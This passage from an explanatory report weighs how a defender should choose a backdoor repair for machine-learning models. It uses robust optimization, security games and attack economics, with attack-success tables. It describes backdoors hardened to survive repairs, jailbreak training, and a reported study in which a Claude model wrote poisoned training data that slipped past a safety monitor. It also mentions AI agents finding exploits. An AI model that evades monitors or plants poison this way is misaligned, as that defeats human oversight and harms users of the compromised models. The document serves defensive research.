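The defender needs a prior within each group but not across groups, because the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups. This suits a defender who can say how word triggers vary but not whether the attacker used a word trigger or a poisoned checkpoint.

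The best repair depends on how the defender groups the attacks. Grouping by how the poison looks separates SIG, the only attack of the seven that keeps correct labels, from the other six. NC's highest group average is then 98.27%, on SIG, and ANP's is 36.42%, so ANP is the best of the four repairs in the original comparison. Grouping by what the attacker could have done separates WaNet and Input-aware, the two attacks that require control of training, from the other five. NC's highest average is then 40.29% and ANP's is 45.27%, so NC is the best.

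*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies group DRO to language models. Its groups are sources of training data, such as mathematics and instruction-following. At each step, the algorithm scores every source by its recent loss, plus a bonus if it hasn't been sampled lately, and trains on the source with the highest score. The paper's "regret" is the sum, over training, of the gap between the loss on the currently worst source and the lowest achievable worst-source loss. This is regret in the online-learning sense, which differs from Savage's minimax regret.

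Zang and colleagues compared the algorithm with sampling all sources equally in six main settings. Accuracy on the weakest source rose in all six, by between 1.4 and 7.0 percentage points, and in five it was the highest of any method tested. Average accuracy rose in three settings and fell by at most 1.5 points in the other three. The algorithm's bookkeeping added almost no training time. A defender could use the same algorithm for repair by treating each family of practice backdoors as a source, but Zang and colleagues used ordinary skill datasets and didn't test compromised models. Their proof also assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

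### Ignoring the rarest perturbations

Another compromise requires a model to resist most perturbations of an input instead of all of them. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) let a classifier fail on a small share of the possible perturbations of each image, such as 1%. They argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of the accuracy loss in adversarial training. For a simple problem with two bell-shaped clusters of data, they proved that when inputs have many dimensions, the accuracy loss nearly disappears with any tolerance above zero, but not with zero tolerance.

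Their algorithm samples random perturbations and minimises the CVaR of the loss, an upper limit on the loss outside the ignored share. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. The table shows accuracy in percent. The third column counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets at least 99% of its random perturbations right, and the last column uses perturbations that a search algorithm chose to fool the classifier.

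| Training method | Clean images | Right on 99% of random perturbations | Searched perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The new method kept nearly all of the clean accuracy and did best against random perturbations, but it gave essentially no protection against an attacker who searches for harmful perturbations. The networks had no planted backdoors, and backdoors would probably make this weakness worse. A trigger is a rare perturbation that someone has chosen, so a repair that can leave out 1% of perturbations can leave out the trigger.

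Robey (2024) later extended the idea from perturbations to whole environments in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, calling it quantile risk minimization. The corresponding rule for repairs would minimise the loss that a repair does not exceed on, say, five of the seven attacks. NC would win easily, with 7.53% to ANP's 39.99%, because the rule discards NC's two failures. CVaR over the worst three attacks includes those failures and favours ANP. The losses that a quantile discards matter most to a defender worried about rare but severe attacks.

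### When the repair data is also suspect

So far, the ambiguity set has contained distributions over attacks. Much of the machine-learning literature instead applies DRO to training examples, giving more weight to those with high losses. This can backfire if an attacker has tampered with the examples. A mislabeled image in the defender's supposedly clean data has a high loss because the model predicts a different label, so a KL or CVaR method would give it more weight.

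Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, warn about this amplification and propose a method that treats the two problems separately. An adversary may inspect the training data and replace a fraction ε of it with anything, and the model must then perform well on any distribution within a Wasserstein ball around the clean one. The method first rewrites the DRO problem as an ordinary average loss plus a penalty on large weights. It then estimates the averages needed during training with an estimator that resists outliers. The error in the final worst-case loss is on the order of √ε, so quadrupling the contamination doubles the bound.

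The guarantee covers models that apply a convex loss to a weighted sum of the inputs, but not deep networks, and Li and colleagues didn't study backdoor repair. The warning is still useful to anyone who fine-tunes a compromised model on downloaded data, because the examples with the highest losses may be untrustworthy.

### Widening the distribution

A defender can also improve P itself. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) did this for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests without a planted backdoor. Earlier adversarial training searched for the worst small perturbation of each prompt in a fixed dataset, and the resulting models still failed on simple rewordings.

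Their method starts from 100 harmful behaviours. For each one, a separate language model that can generate a prompt to fit a given answer writes 1,000 prompts, and the researchers keep the 16 that work best on the target model. They then search for the worst perturbation of each prompt's internal representation and train the target model to refuse. The objective averages a local worst case over prompts, so it combines the expected-case and worst-case approaches, but it is not DRO over a ball of distributions.

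The evaluation used five kinds of attack on 100 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. On Llama-3-8B, attacks broke 36% of the requests with the method, compared with 77% with the next-best defence. On Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 18% and 75%. The generated prompts and the perturbations were both necessary. With the prompts but no perturbations, attacks broke 88% of the requests on Llama.

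The improvement came mainly on one attack, which generates prompts in the same way as the training method. Against that attack, the attack success rate on Llama fell to 32%, while every earlier adversarial-training method left it at 77% or more. On the other four attacks, several existing defences did about as well. The test is therefore clearer evidence of the benefit of including an attack in the training distribution than of protection against unfamiliar attacks. Llama's score for answering harmless requests that look harmful fell from 0.660 to 0.464, about the same as after older adversarial training.

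Hu and colleagues didn't test backdoored models. The closest equivalent for repair would be to generate a wide range of triggers and search for the worst shift around each one. Their generator works from examples of natural language, so it probably wouldn't produce a nonsense trigger that an attacker made up.

### Choosing the radius

The standard ways to choose ρ rely on data. With N independent samples from the true distribution, statisticians can calculate how large the ball must be to contain that distribution with, say, 95% confidence. The ball shrinks as N grows. Kuhn and colleagues report that for one family of sets related to KL, the radius should fall in proportion to 1/N.

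A defender usually can't use these rules, because a list of published attacks isn't a random sample of the attacks that real models contain. Putting N = 7 into a formula would give a precise radius with no justification. A company that had investigated hundreds of compromised models could come closer to a random sample, although it would still be missing the backdoors it had failed to find.

The alternative is judgement, which is easier with some sets than with others. Few people could say whether a KL radius of 0.019 is large. The CVaR limit is more natural to judge because it is the largest factor by which the probability of an attack could exceed the defender's estimate. ANP becomes better than NC once that factor exceeds about 1.95. Between the two-stage plans, fine-tuning remains the better fallback until the factor reaches about 5. A defender who thinks their estimates could be off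 by a factor of three can therefore choose ANP over NC, and fine-tuning as the fallback, without settling on an exact radius.

DRO replaces an unknown prior with an unknown radius. This still has some value, because a prior over seven attacks requires six independent probabilities, while the radius is one number that often needs to be only roughly right. Putting a second prior over the possible priors wouldn't achieve the same thing, because expected loss depends on the second prior only through the average of the priors. The defender would be back to the ordinary expected-case objective.

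But with DRO, the defender still has to choose the prior P, and a poor choice can matter more than the radius. If the list of attacks includes SIG twice and gives each entry the same probability, ANP beats NC at every value of s, from the worst single attack to the full average. Varying the radius therefore wouldn't reveal that the duplicate entry had decided the result.

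## What changes if the attacker can respond to the repair?

The comparisons of NC, ANP and the other repairs treated the attack as unknown but fixed, so the choice of repair changed each attack's ASR but not its probability. Whether this assumption is realistic depends on what the attacker knew while building the backdoor and whether they can attack again. In the table, x(r) is the probability that the defender uses repair r.

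| Situation | What the attacker knows | What the defender should minimise |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker finished before anyone knew about the repair | Nothing about the repair | Average loss under a prior, Σ p(a) L(r,a) |
| The attacker designed the backdoor around the repairs they expected | Which repairs defenders use, and perhaps how often | Largest average loss, max over a of Σ x(r) L(r,a) |
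| The attacker can attack the repaired model again | The repaired model itself | Largest loss, max over a of L(r,a) |

A compromised checkpoint uploaded in 2023 can survive a repair invented in 2026 only by chance, because the attacker could not have planned for that repair. The expected-case objective therefore suits this kind of attack, with distributionally robust optimization (DRO) if the prior is unreliable.

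A defender examining one suspect model still acts after the attacker. But once most defenders use the same repair, new attackers can expect it and plan around it. Minimax is then suitable if the attacker is well informed and wants exactly what the defender wants to avoid. If the attacker's aims or knowledge are uncertain, the defender can still use a prior over attacks, but that prior has to change with the repair.

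An attacker may also be able to act again after the repair, for example by poisoning the data for the next round of fine-tuning or by searching released weights for inputs that bring the bad behaviour back. Minimax fits best here because the attacker can respond to the repair the defender actually used.

### Chance and strategy

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, studied how to divide a fixed budget for protecting several sites, assuming that the benefit at each site is proportional to the money spent there. The best plan concentrates the budget on the sites where it has the most impact if chance decides which site is hit, but spreads it to limit the damage at the most vulnerable site if an opponent decides.

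In this example with invented numbers, two sites would each suffer damage of 100 if unprotected. The defender has six units of budget, and each unit prevents damage of 10 at the first site or 5 at the second. For the average, both sites are assumed to be equally likely to suffer damage.

| Units at first and second site | Damage at first site | Damage at second site | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
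| 6 and 0 | 40 | 100 | **70** | 100 |
| 3 and 3 | 70 | 85 | 77.5 | 85 |
| 2 and 4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | **80** |

A defender facing an opponent should spend twice as much at the site where spending is half as effective. The even split, which is proportional to the damage at stake, is not best by either measure. Golany and colleagues likewise found that neither of their solutions matched the common practice of proportional allocation.

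For a repair, the sites could be families of backdoors and the budget could be the number of training examples. If backdoors occurred by chance, a defender would train mostly against the families that are common and easy to remove, but an opponent who saw this would use one of the others. The best allocations for the two cases differ this sharply only because the benefit is proportional to the number of examples. If the first few examples from each family provided most of the benefit, spreading examples across families would make sense even against chance.

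An attacker can also change how hard they try. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, found that stronger defences can lead an attacker to put in more effort to make up for the lower chance of success, or less effort because attacking has become less worthwhile. An ASR measured with 10% of the training data poisoned may therefore become outdated even if attackers keep using the same kind of trigger.

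### Backdoors built to survive a repair

Wei and colleagues tested how well repairs hold up when the attacker prepares for them. They strengthened three backdoors, at three levels, so that further training would be less likely to remove them. They then applied plain fine-tuning, their own method D3, and FT-SAM, a version of fine-tuning that favours weights whose loss stays low under small changes. The table gives the remaining attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

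| Backdoor | Repair | Ordinary | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fine-tuning | 1.48 | 26.30 | 33.01 | 71.24 |
| | FT-SAM | 2.28 | 17.74 | 36.34 | 54.79 |
| | D3 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| Blended | Fine-tuning | 96.11 | 71.80 | 83.42 | 82.17 |
| | FT-SAM | 11.61 | 72.71 | 82.80 | 91.93 |
| | D3 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 1.22 | 2.74 |
| WaNet | Fine-tuning | 17.10 | 15.88 | 18.47 | 21.38 |
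| | FT-SAM | 1.31 | 5.57 | 10.97 | 18.87 |
| | D3 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.48 |

On the ordinary backdoors, FT-SAM beats fine-tuning under every objective. On the strongest versions, its average is slightly better (55% versus 58% for fine-tuning, where lower is better), but its worst case is higher (92% versus 82%). An attacker who prepared for FT-SAM would have removed most of its advantage.

D3 stays below 3% throughout, so a defender who could use it would choose it either way. The result is good evidence that D3 resists one sensible countermeasure. But D3's inventors devised that countermeasure themselves, and they didn't search for the backdoor that would best resist D3. An attacker with a copy of D3 could keep testing a backdoor against it and adjusting the backdoor.

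Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, studied this kind of repeated practice against a different defence, the screening of training data. They told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing a safety monitor. Claude could practise on the monitor, which resembled ones Anthropic uses in production, and it succeeded given enough attempts.

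The result shows that a screen's record on ordinary data is a poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker who can practise on it. It doesn't show that such data would get through all of Anthropic's checks, because the contest was deliberately one-sided and the monitor is only one of several defences. A repair's ASR on published attacks is probably also a poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker who can practise on it, so it is risky to rely on a published repair on that basis.

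### Committing to a plan in advance

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a plan, and the follower sees it and responds. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes two systems based on this idea. One scheduled police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and the other assigned air marshals to flights. The plan is a set of probabilities, such as a 30% chance of checking a certain road on any given day. The attacker may learn these probabilities by watching but can't tell where the police will be today.

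Committing first can be an advantage. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Column c | Column d |
|---|---|---|
| Row a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at once, the leader picks a, which gives the leader more whatever the follower does. The follower therefore picks c, and the leader gets 1. But if the leader commits to choosing between a and b by tossing a coin, the follower expects 0.5 from either c or d. If the follower picks d, the leader gets 2.5 on average. Committing to choose b slightly more often than a would make d strictly better for the follower.

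In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, committing first brings no such advantage. The minimax plan is best whether or not the attacker sees it. Choosing a repair is a zero-sum game if the attacker wants the highest ASR, the defender wants the lowest, and neither cares about anything else.

Security games are usually not zero-sum, so a defender who wants to limit their own losses shouldn't simply try to minimize the attacker's payoff. In another of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, an attacker finds three targets equally attractive, but the defender gains different amounts from catching them at each one. Guarding each target a third of the time minimizes the best payoff the attacker can get, but the defender maximizes their own worst-case payoff by guarding the targets 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time.

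### Choosing a repair at random

Randomizing can help when each repair is weak against a different attack. Suppose that the attacker will use SIG or SSBA and the defender will use NC or ANP. The ASRs from the earlier comparison were:

| | SIG | SSBA | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 98.27 | 0.58 | 98.27 |
| ANP | 36.42 | 60.17 | 60.17 |
| NC with probability 19.6%, otherwise ANP | 48.5 | 48.5 | **48.5** |

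If the defender uses NC with probability q and ANP otherwise, the expected ASR is 36.42 + 61.85q against SIG and 60.17 − 59.59q against SSBA. The two are equal at q = 0.196, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either attack. Using NC about 20% of the time lowers the worst expected ASR from 60.2% with ANP alone to 48.5%, even though NC alone has a much higher worst-case ASR than ANP.

The defender can publish the 20% figure and the code for both repairs, but the attacker must not be able to learn or predict the outcome of the random draw before they finish building the backdoor. If the attacker knew the outcome, they would use SIG against NC and SSBA against ANP. The expected ASR would then be 0.196 × 98.27 + 0.804 × 60.17, or 67.6%, which is worse than the 60.17% from using ANP alone.

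The same thing happens if the attacker can plant both backdoors in one model, assuming each responds to repair as it would alone. The attacker can then use whichever trigger better survives the repair the defender draws. In related work on security games, Korzhyk and colleagues found that when an attacker can hit only one target, the best plan against an attacker who watches the defender is usually also a best plan against one who doesn't. This is often not true when the attacker can hit several targets at once.

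Randomizing also doesn't help if one attack is strong against every repair, as Blended is against the four compared earlier. If the attacker can use Blended, sometimes using a repair other than ANP raises the worst expected ASR above ANP's 84.88%.

The earlier two-stage plan, which runs NC and then fine-tunes if NC finds nothing, is far better than randomizing, even against SIG and SSBA. It leaves an ASR of 2.37% against SIG and 0.58% against SSBA. Randomizing doesn't use what NC finds in the model, so it makes sense mainly when the defender can't combine repairs or learn anything useful by inspection. Randomizing also lowers only the average over many draws. A defender with a single model containing SIG has about a one-in-five chance of drawing NC, which leaves the backdoor fully working.

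### When the attacker's aims are uncertain

Not every attacker studies the defence. Suppose that a share w of attackers learn how often the defender uses each repair and pick whichever of SIG and SSBA works better, while the rest use SSBA out of habit. This is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender has a prior p(t) over types of attacker t and minimises

Σ p(t) L(x, a_t(x))

Here x is the defender's plan, and a_t(x) is the attack that type t would choose after seeing it. The objective is an average over attacker types, but each type chooses its own best attack against x.

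If the defender always uses NC, the expected ASR is 0.58% from habitual attackers and 98.27% from attackers who respond. The 20% plan gives 48.5% for both types. NC alone is therefore better if w, the share of attackers who respond, is below about 49%. At w = 30%, its expected ASR is 29.9%. So the presence of some attackers who respond doesn't by itself justify planning for the worst one.

A defender who can't estimate w can use minimax regret, which here compares each plan with the best plan against the actual attacker.

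| Rule | Use of NC | ASR, habitual attacker | ASR, responding attacker | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, w below 49% | 100% | 0.58 | 98.27 | 49.8 |
| Minimax regret | 59% | 25.0 | 72.9 | **24.4** |
| Minimax | 20% | 48.5 | 48.5 | 47.9 |

The regret rule picks a compromise that is 24.4 points behind the best plan in either case. Security games use the same idea on a larger scale when the defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) includes regret-based methods for this problem in its survey. In a common version, the defender gives a range for each target's value to the attacker, then chooses the plan with the smallest regret over all values in those ranges. Someone protecting a wildlife park, for example, might know roughly which areas poachers prefer but not how likely each preference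 is.

Bayesian Stackelberg games are also hard to solve. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard and that the exact algorithms are practical only for small security games. This difficulty would matter little to a defender with a handful of repairs, but could matter to one choosing among many combinations and settings.

### Deriving a prior from the attacker's decision

A prior based on how the attacker would decide can take the repair into account. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua describe how to build one:

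1. Write down the attacker's choice as a decision problem, with the possible attacks, their chances of success and the attacker's payoffs.
2. Where the defender is unsure of a payoff or a probability, use a range of values with a distribution over them.
3. Draw one set of values and work out which attack would be best for the attacker.
4. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is its probability.

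An attacker might prefer SIG to SSBA because SIG's poisoned images keep their correct labels and are harder to spot. The defender guesses that the attacker would give up between 0 and 50 points of ASR for this advantage, with every value equally likely. If the defender uses ANP, SSBA's ASR is 23.75 points higher than SIG's, so the attacker picks SIG only if they would give up more than that, which has a probability of 52.5%. If the defender uses NC, the attacker always picks SIG.

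| Repair | Probability of SIG | Expected ASR | Expected ASR with SIG fixed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 100% | 98.3 | 49.4 |
| ANP | 52.5% | **47.7** | **48.3** |

With a fixed prior, the two repairs look almost equally good. When the prior allows for the attacker's response, ANP is better by more than 50 points. Both calculations use the expected-case objective, so the defender can take a strategic attacker into account without switching to minimax.

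The method gets harder if the attacker has to guess which repair the defender will use. The defender must then model the attacker's model of the defender, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop at the level where they have no more information, put an uninformative distribution there, and check how much the answer depends on it. Standard game theory avoids the regress by assuming that both sides know each other's payoffs, or at least share the same prior over them. Rios and Rios Insua consider this assumption unrealistic because attackers try to conceal such information.

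In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues adapt the approach to attacks on machine-learning systems, including data poisoning. They distinguish between attackers who see the defence before acting, attackers who don't, and attackers who know only part of it. Each type requires a different model of how the attacker decides.

The model also has to include what the attacker can find out. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. Attack B looks like the better choice for the attacker, so the obvious defence is to protect only against B.

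But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, and protecting against both saves 576,000. An attacker who can test a backdoor on a copy of the repaired model is in a similar position, and defenders may underestimate how often such an attacker will abandon the most popular backdoor.

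### Misjudging the attacker

Any model of the attacker can be wrong. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, simulated defenders who place decoys in computer networks with real software vulnerabilities. The standard Stackelberg plan assumes an attacker who always picks the best target. The alternative assumes one who picks target j with probability

exp(λU_j) / Σ exp(λU_k)

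where U_j is the attacker's expected payoff from target j. The attacker chooses at random when λ = 0 and almost never makes a mistake when λ is large. Planning for this imperfect attacker gave better results than the standard plan in all 144 scenarios in which the defender had misjudged the attacker, and in 25 variations of the game's settings. The improvement ranged from 46% to 175%.

Most of the advantage came from how the two plans treat ties. The best Stackelberg plan often leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets, as the coin toss did in the earlier example. The standard theory assumes the attacker then picks the target that is best for the defender. In one network, nine targets were tied, with payoffs to the defender between −63.1 and −91.7. Assuming a favourable choice made the plan look about 17 points better than it was.

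The tie between SIG and SSBA is harmless because the defender loses equally from either. It could do harm if the attacker valued both backdoors equally but one caused the defender more damage. A defender who randomizes between repairs should therefore check what happens if the attacker picks the more damaging of two tied attacks.

Two other 2026 results show that the details of the attacker model matter. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) simulated a convoy choosing a route through hostile territory and found that adversarial risk analysis, with a prior over types of opponent, gave the convoy an advantage. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) modelled poachers using data from a national park and found that more risk-averse poachers spread their attacks over more targets, which changed where the rangers should patrol. None of these experiments involved compromised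 models, so they support the general method more than any particular estimate of what someone planting a backdoor would do.

### How long a prior from past attacks stays valid

Brown and Cox point out that publishing a risk estimate can change the risk it describes. A defender's ranking of likely attacks becomes wrong if attackers avoid the ones at the top. But attackers who are unsure what will work may copy the defender's list of the most promising attacks, which makes the ranking accurate even if someone drew it up at random. A benchmark that ranks backdoors by how well they survive a popular repair could likewise lead attackers to use the ones it ranks highest.

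Past success rates can also be misleading about what will happen after a change in defence. Brown and Cox give a made-up record of attacks by two groups:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups, but A looks more dangerous in the totals only because elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only the totals would therefore strengthen the defence against A. If this pushes elite attackers towards B, their success rate rises from 50% to 91%. Similarly, one kind of backdoor may have a high success rate in past incidents mainly because skilled attackers preferred it.

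A prior based on past attacks is most reliable for models whose weights and training data attackers could last alter before the repair became known. That last opportunity may come much later than the model's release. For newer models, the prior can still work if most attackers reuse old methods without studying the defence. In the example with habitual attackers, the defender could keep using NC until nearly half of the attackers were responding to it.

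The prior also matters less if attackers have little to gain by switching. When NC is the standard repair, an attacker who switches from SSBA to SIG raises the ASR from 0.58% to 98.27%, so a record dominated by SSBA would probably go out of date quickly. With D3, the highest ASR among the seven ordinary attacks was 1.31%, and strengthening three of them in advance raised it only to 2.74%. Attackers might still find a new attack that defeats D3, but switching between the known ones would gain them almost nothing.

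Once a repair with large gaps like NC's becomes standard, a defender should stop relying on the old attack frequencies for new models. They can count attacks again using only models built since then, though this takes time and misses undetected backdoors. Until they have enough cases, they can model the attacker's choice under each repair, or use minimax if they know too little about the attacker to do that.

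## What does the economics of attacks say about how much to repair, and when?

Attackers who can respond to a repair can also decide that an attack isn't worth making. Planting a backdoor takes time and money, and so does turning a working trigger into profit. A defender who knows roughly what attacks cost and earn can assign some of them a very low probability, and can sometimes wait for an attack before paying to stop it.

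### The weakest link

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city wall to describe three ways a system's safety can depend on the people who protect it. If the wall's strength comes from everyone's combined work, safety depends on total effort. If attackers climb over the lowest point, safety depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best shot.

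*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) models a system's protection as the average, the minimum or the maximum of the participants' protection levels. Suppose three companies supply a model's training data, and their checks catch 90%, 90% and 30% of poisoned documents. The checks catch 70% on average if attackers pick a supplier at random, but only 30% if attackers know which supplier is weakest and target it. Better checks at the two stronger suppliers would help only against attackers who pick at random.

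Varian finds that when a system is only as reliable as its weakest link, the participant with the least to gain per unit of cost determines that reliability, because the others gain nothing by doing more. Adding participants then makes the system less reliable, which is a problem for models that learn from thousands of websites. Adding them makes the system more reliable when reliability depends on everyone's total effort.

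Minimax scores a repair by the attack it handles worst, which is the weakest-link view of attacks. But Varian's model of a single attacker and defender shows that a defence doesn't always have to be perfect. If effort costs the defender less than the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the defender does just enough to keep the attacker from trying.

### Attacks that lose money

Most Internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, which is hard to explain if attackers always find the weakest link. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that an attacker who targets many people has to profit on average. This attacker faces a sum-of-effort defence, because the return depends on how well the whole population resists.

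Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, states the condition as

E[G] − C > 0

Here E[G] is the average gain over all attempts, including failures, and C is the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money.

One of Florêncio and Herley's examples is breaking into bank accounts by learning the name of the owner's dog. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this works on one person in 10,000, a success earns $2,000, and learning each name costs $1. An attack on a million people opens 100 accounts and earns $200,000, but it costs $1 million. Each of those 100 accounts is well worth attacking, but the attacker loses money because they can't tell in advance which accounts will open.

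To break even, the attacker would need a visible sign that is about five times as common among vulnerable people as among everyone else. This ratio rises quickly as victims get rarer or attempts get more expensive. In Herley's example, one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, so the sign has to be 500 times as common. For comparison, he cites figures showing that a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it.

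The same condition applies to planting a backdoor. If earnings are proportional to the ASR, backdoor a is worth planting only when

ASR(r,a) × g > C(a)

where g is what the attacker would earn if the trigger always worked. Suppose that g is $100,000 and the backdoor costs $60,000 to plant and use. If attackers expect a repair that leaves the backdoor working 40% of the time, as ANP does with LF, they expect to earn $40,000 and lose $20,000 overall. A mediocre repair can therefore deter an attack that it wouldn't stop.

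Deterrence works only before the attacker has paid to plant the backdoor, though. Once it is in the weights, the attacker will use it if the earnings exceed the small cost of entering the trigger. The profit condition helps a defender estimate how likely it is that someone planted a backdoor, but gives little reassurance about one that is already there.

There is good evidence that ordinary attackers avoid unnecessary work. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) analysed attacks on more than a million computers between 2009 and 2012. For each version of a program, one vulnerability accounted for the great majority of attacks, and attackers took about two years to replace an old exploit with a new one. In the paper's model, a new exploit adds income only from machines that the old ones can't reach, so it becomes worthwhile only after many users have updated.

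If people who plant backdoors are equally slow to change methods, a prior based on past attacks will stay useful for longer. But Allodi and Massacci model only attackers who want as many victims as possible. They say there is little or no data to test a model of attackers who pursue a particular target.

### Attackers who don't need an average profit

An attacker who puts effort into each victim needs victims worth far more than average, and must be able to recognise them. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that such attackers therefore ignore most people. A bank, or the developer of a model that banks use, can't expect to be ignored, because its value is easy to see. The paper also limits its argument to attackers who want money, while spies, saboteurs and people with a political cause may not need a profit.

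Copying a model into many products can make a backdoor worth planting even for attackers who do want money. Herley calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people adds little to its cost. Suppose a backdoor costs $50,000 to plant and earns $1 per user. It loses $40,000 with 10,000 users and makes $950,000 with a million. The cost may not rise with model size either, since Souly and colleagues needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents for small and large models.

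Herley points out that scalable attacks are normally easy to notice because they reach millions of people at once. A backdoor can escape notice because the attacker can use the trigger as rarely as they like.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers an attack on an AI system that many financial firms share. Such a system is probably the best defended target, and attacking it invites retaliation, so criminals will prefer easier targets until enough firms depend on it. These obstacles hardly deter a state that wants to cause disruption. They therefore make ordinary attacks on the shared system rarer without making the most damaging ones rarer. Past incidents, which were mostly ordinary crime, are a poor guide to the most damaging attacks.

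This theoretical result assumes such an attacker exists and doesn't establish how likely an attack is. But it means that a defender can't use crime statistics to rule one out. The objection matters most to a defender who uses conditional value at risk with a small share, because that objective depends only on the most damaging attacks.

### What cheaper attacks change

AI has lowered the costs on which the profit condition depends. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that language models would make it worthwhile to attack software with few users and to tailor attacks to individual victims. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported 54 extensions as vulnerable, of which 19 were, and three of the flaws were severe. The search cost $270, or about $14 per vulnerable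 extension. Carlini and colleagues still considered that too expensive for an attacker, but expected prices to fall. One newer model was already better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in emails, at less than a hundredth of the price.

By December 2025, one kind of attack had become slightly profitable. Anthropic reported that AI agents had found two previously unknown flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and had written exploits worth $3,694. With GPT-5, this cost $3,476 in model usage. Checking one contract cost $1.22 on average, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025). At that price, $3,476 pays for about 2,850 checks, so each check was worth about $1.30 on average, although only about one in 1,400 found a flaw. The attack just meets Herley's condition, if we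 ignore the cost of staff and of getting away with the money.

Real attacks followed in 2026. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* describes the first two known exploits of working zero-knowledge circuits, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. These systems had been fairly safe because few attackers would spend weeks learning how they worked. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency says that free hacking tools and cheap models have reduced attackers' costs, and that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. This is what the profit condition predicts, because old weaknesses become worth exploiting when costs fall.

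The increase may differ between kinds of attacker. The risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) predict more attacks overall but fewer in one espionage scenario.

Florêncio and Herley's argument still holds, but it now rules out fewer attacks. If AI cut the cost of learning a dog's name from $1 to 5 cents, the attack on a million people would make $150,000 instead of losing $800,000. A defender who ignored an attack because it took attackers too much work should recalculate its cost regularly. None of these studies measured the cost of planting a backdoor. But in the experiment by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, Claude wrote harmful training data that passed a safety screen, so the labour cost of tailored poison is probably falling too.

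### Waiting to see what attackers exploit

A defender who can't estimate attackers' costs can learn from their choices. Böhme and Moore (2010) call their model of this the iterated weakest link.

1. An asset faces n threats, and the defender can buy a separate defence against each. The defender knows what the defences cost but has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost the attacker.
2. In each round, the defender decides which defences to buy.
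3. The attacker, who knows the true costs, uses the cheapest attack that still works, provided it is profitable.
4. The defender sees which attack this was and can block it in the next round.

Böhme and Moore compared a static defender, who has to buy all defences at the start, with a dynamic one, who can add more later. In their example, the asset is worth $1 million, a successful attack costs the defender $25,000, and there are 25 threats. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each of the others $1,000 more than the one before. In the table, "return" means the return on security spending.

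| | No uncertainty | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static: defences bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Static: rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Static: return | 51.5% | 31.2% | – | – |
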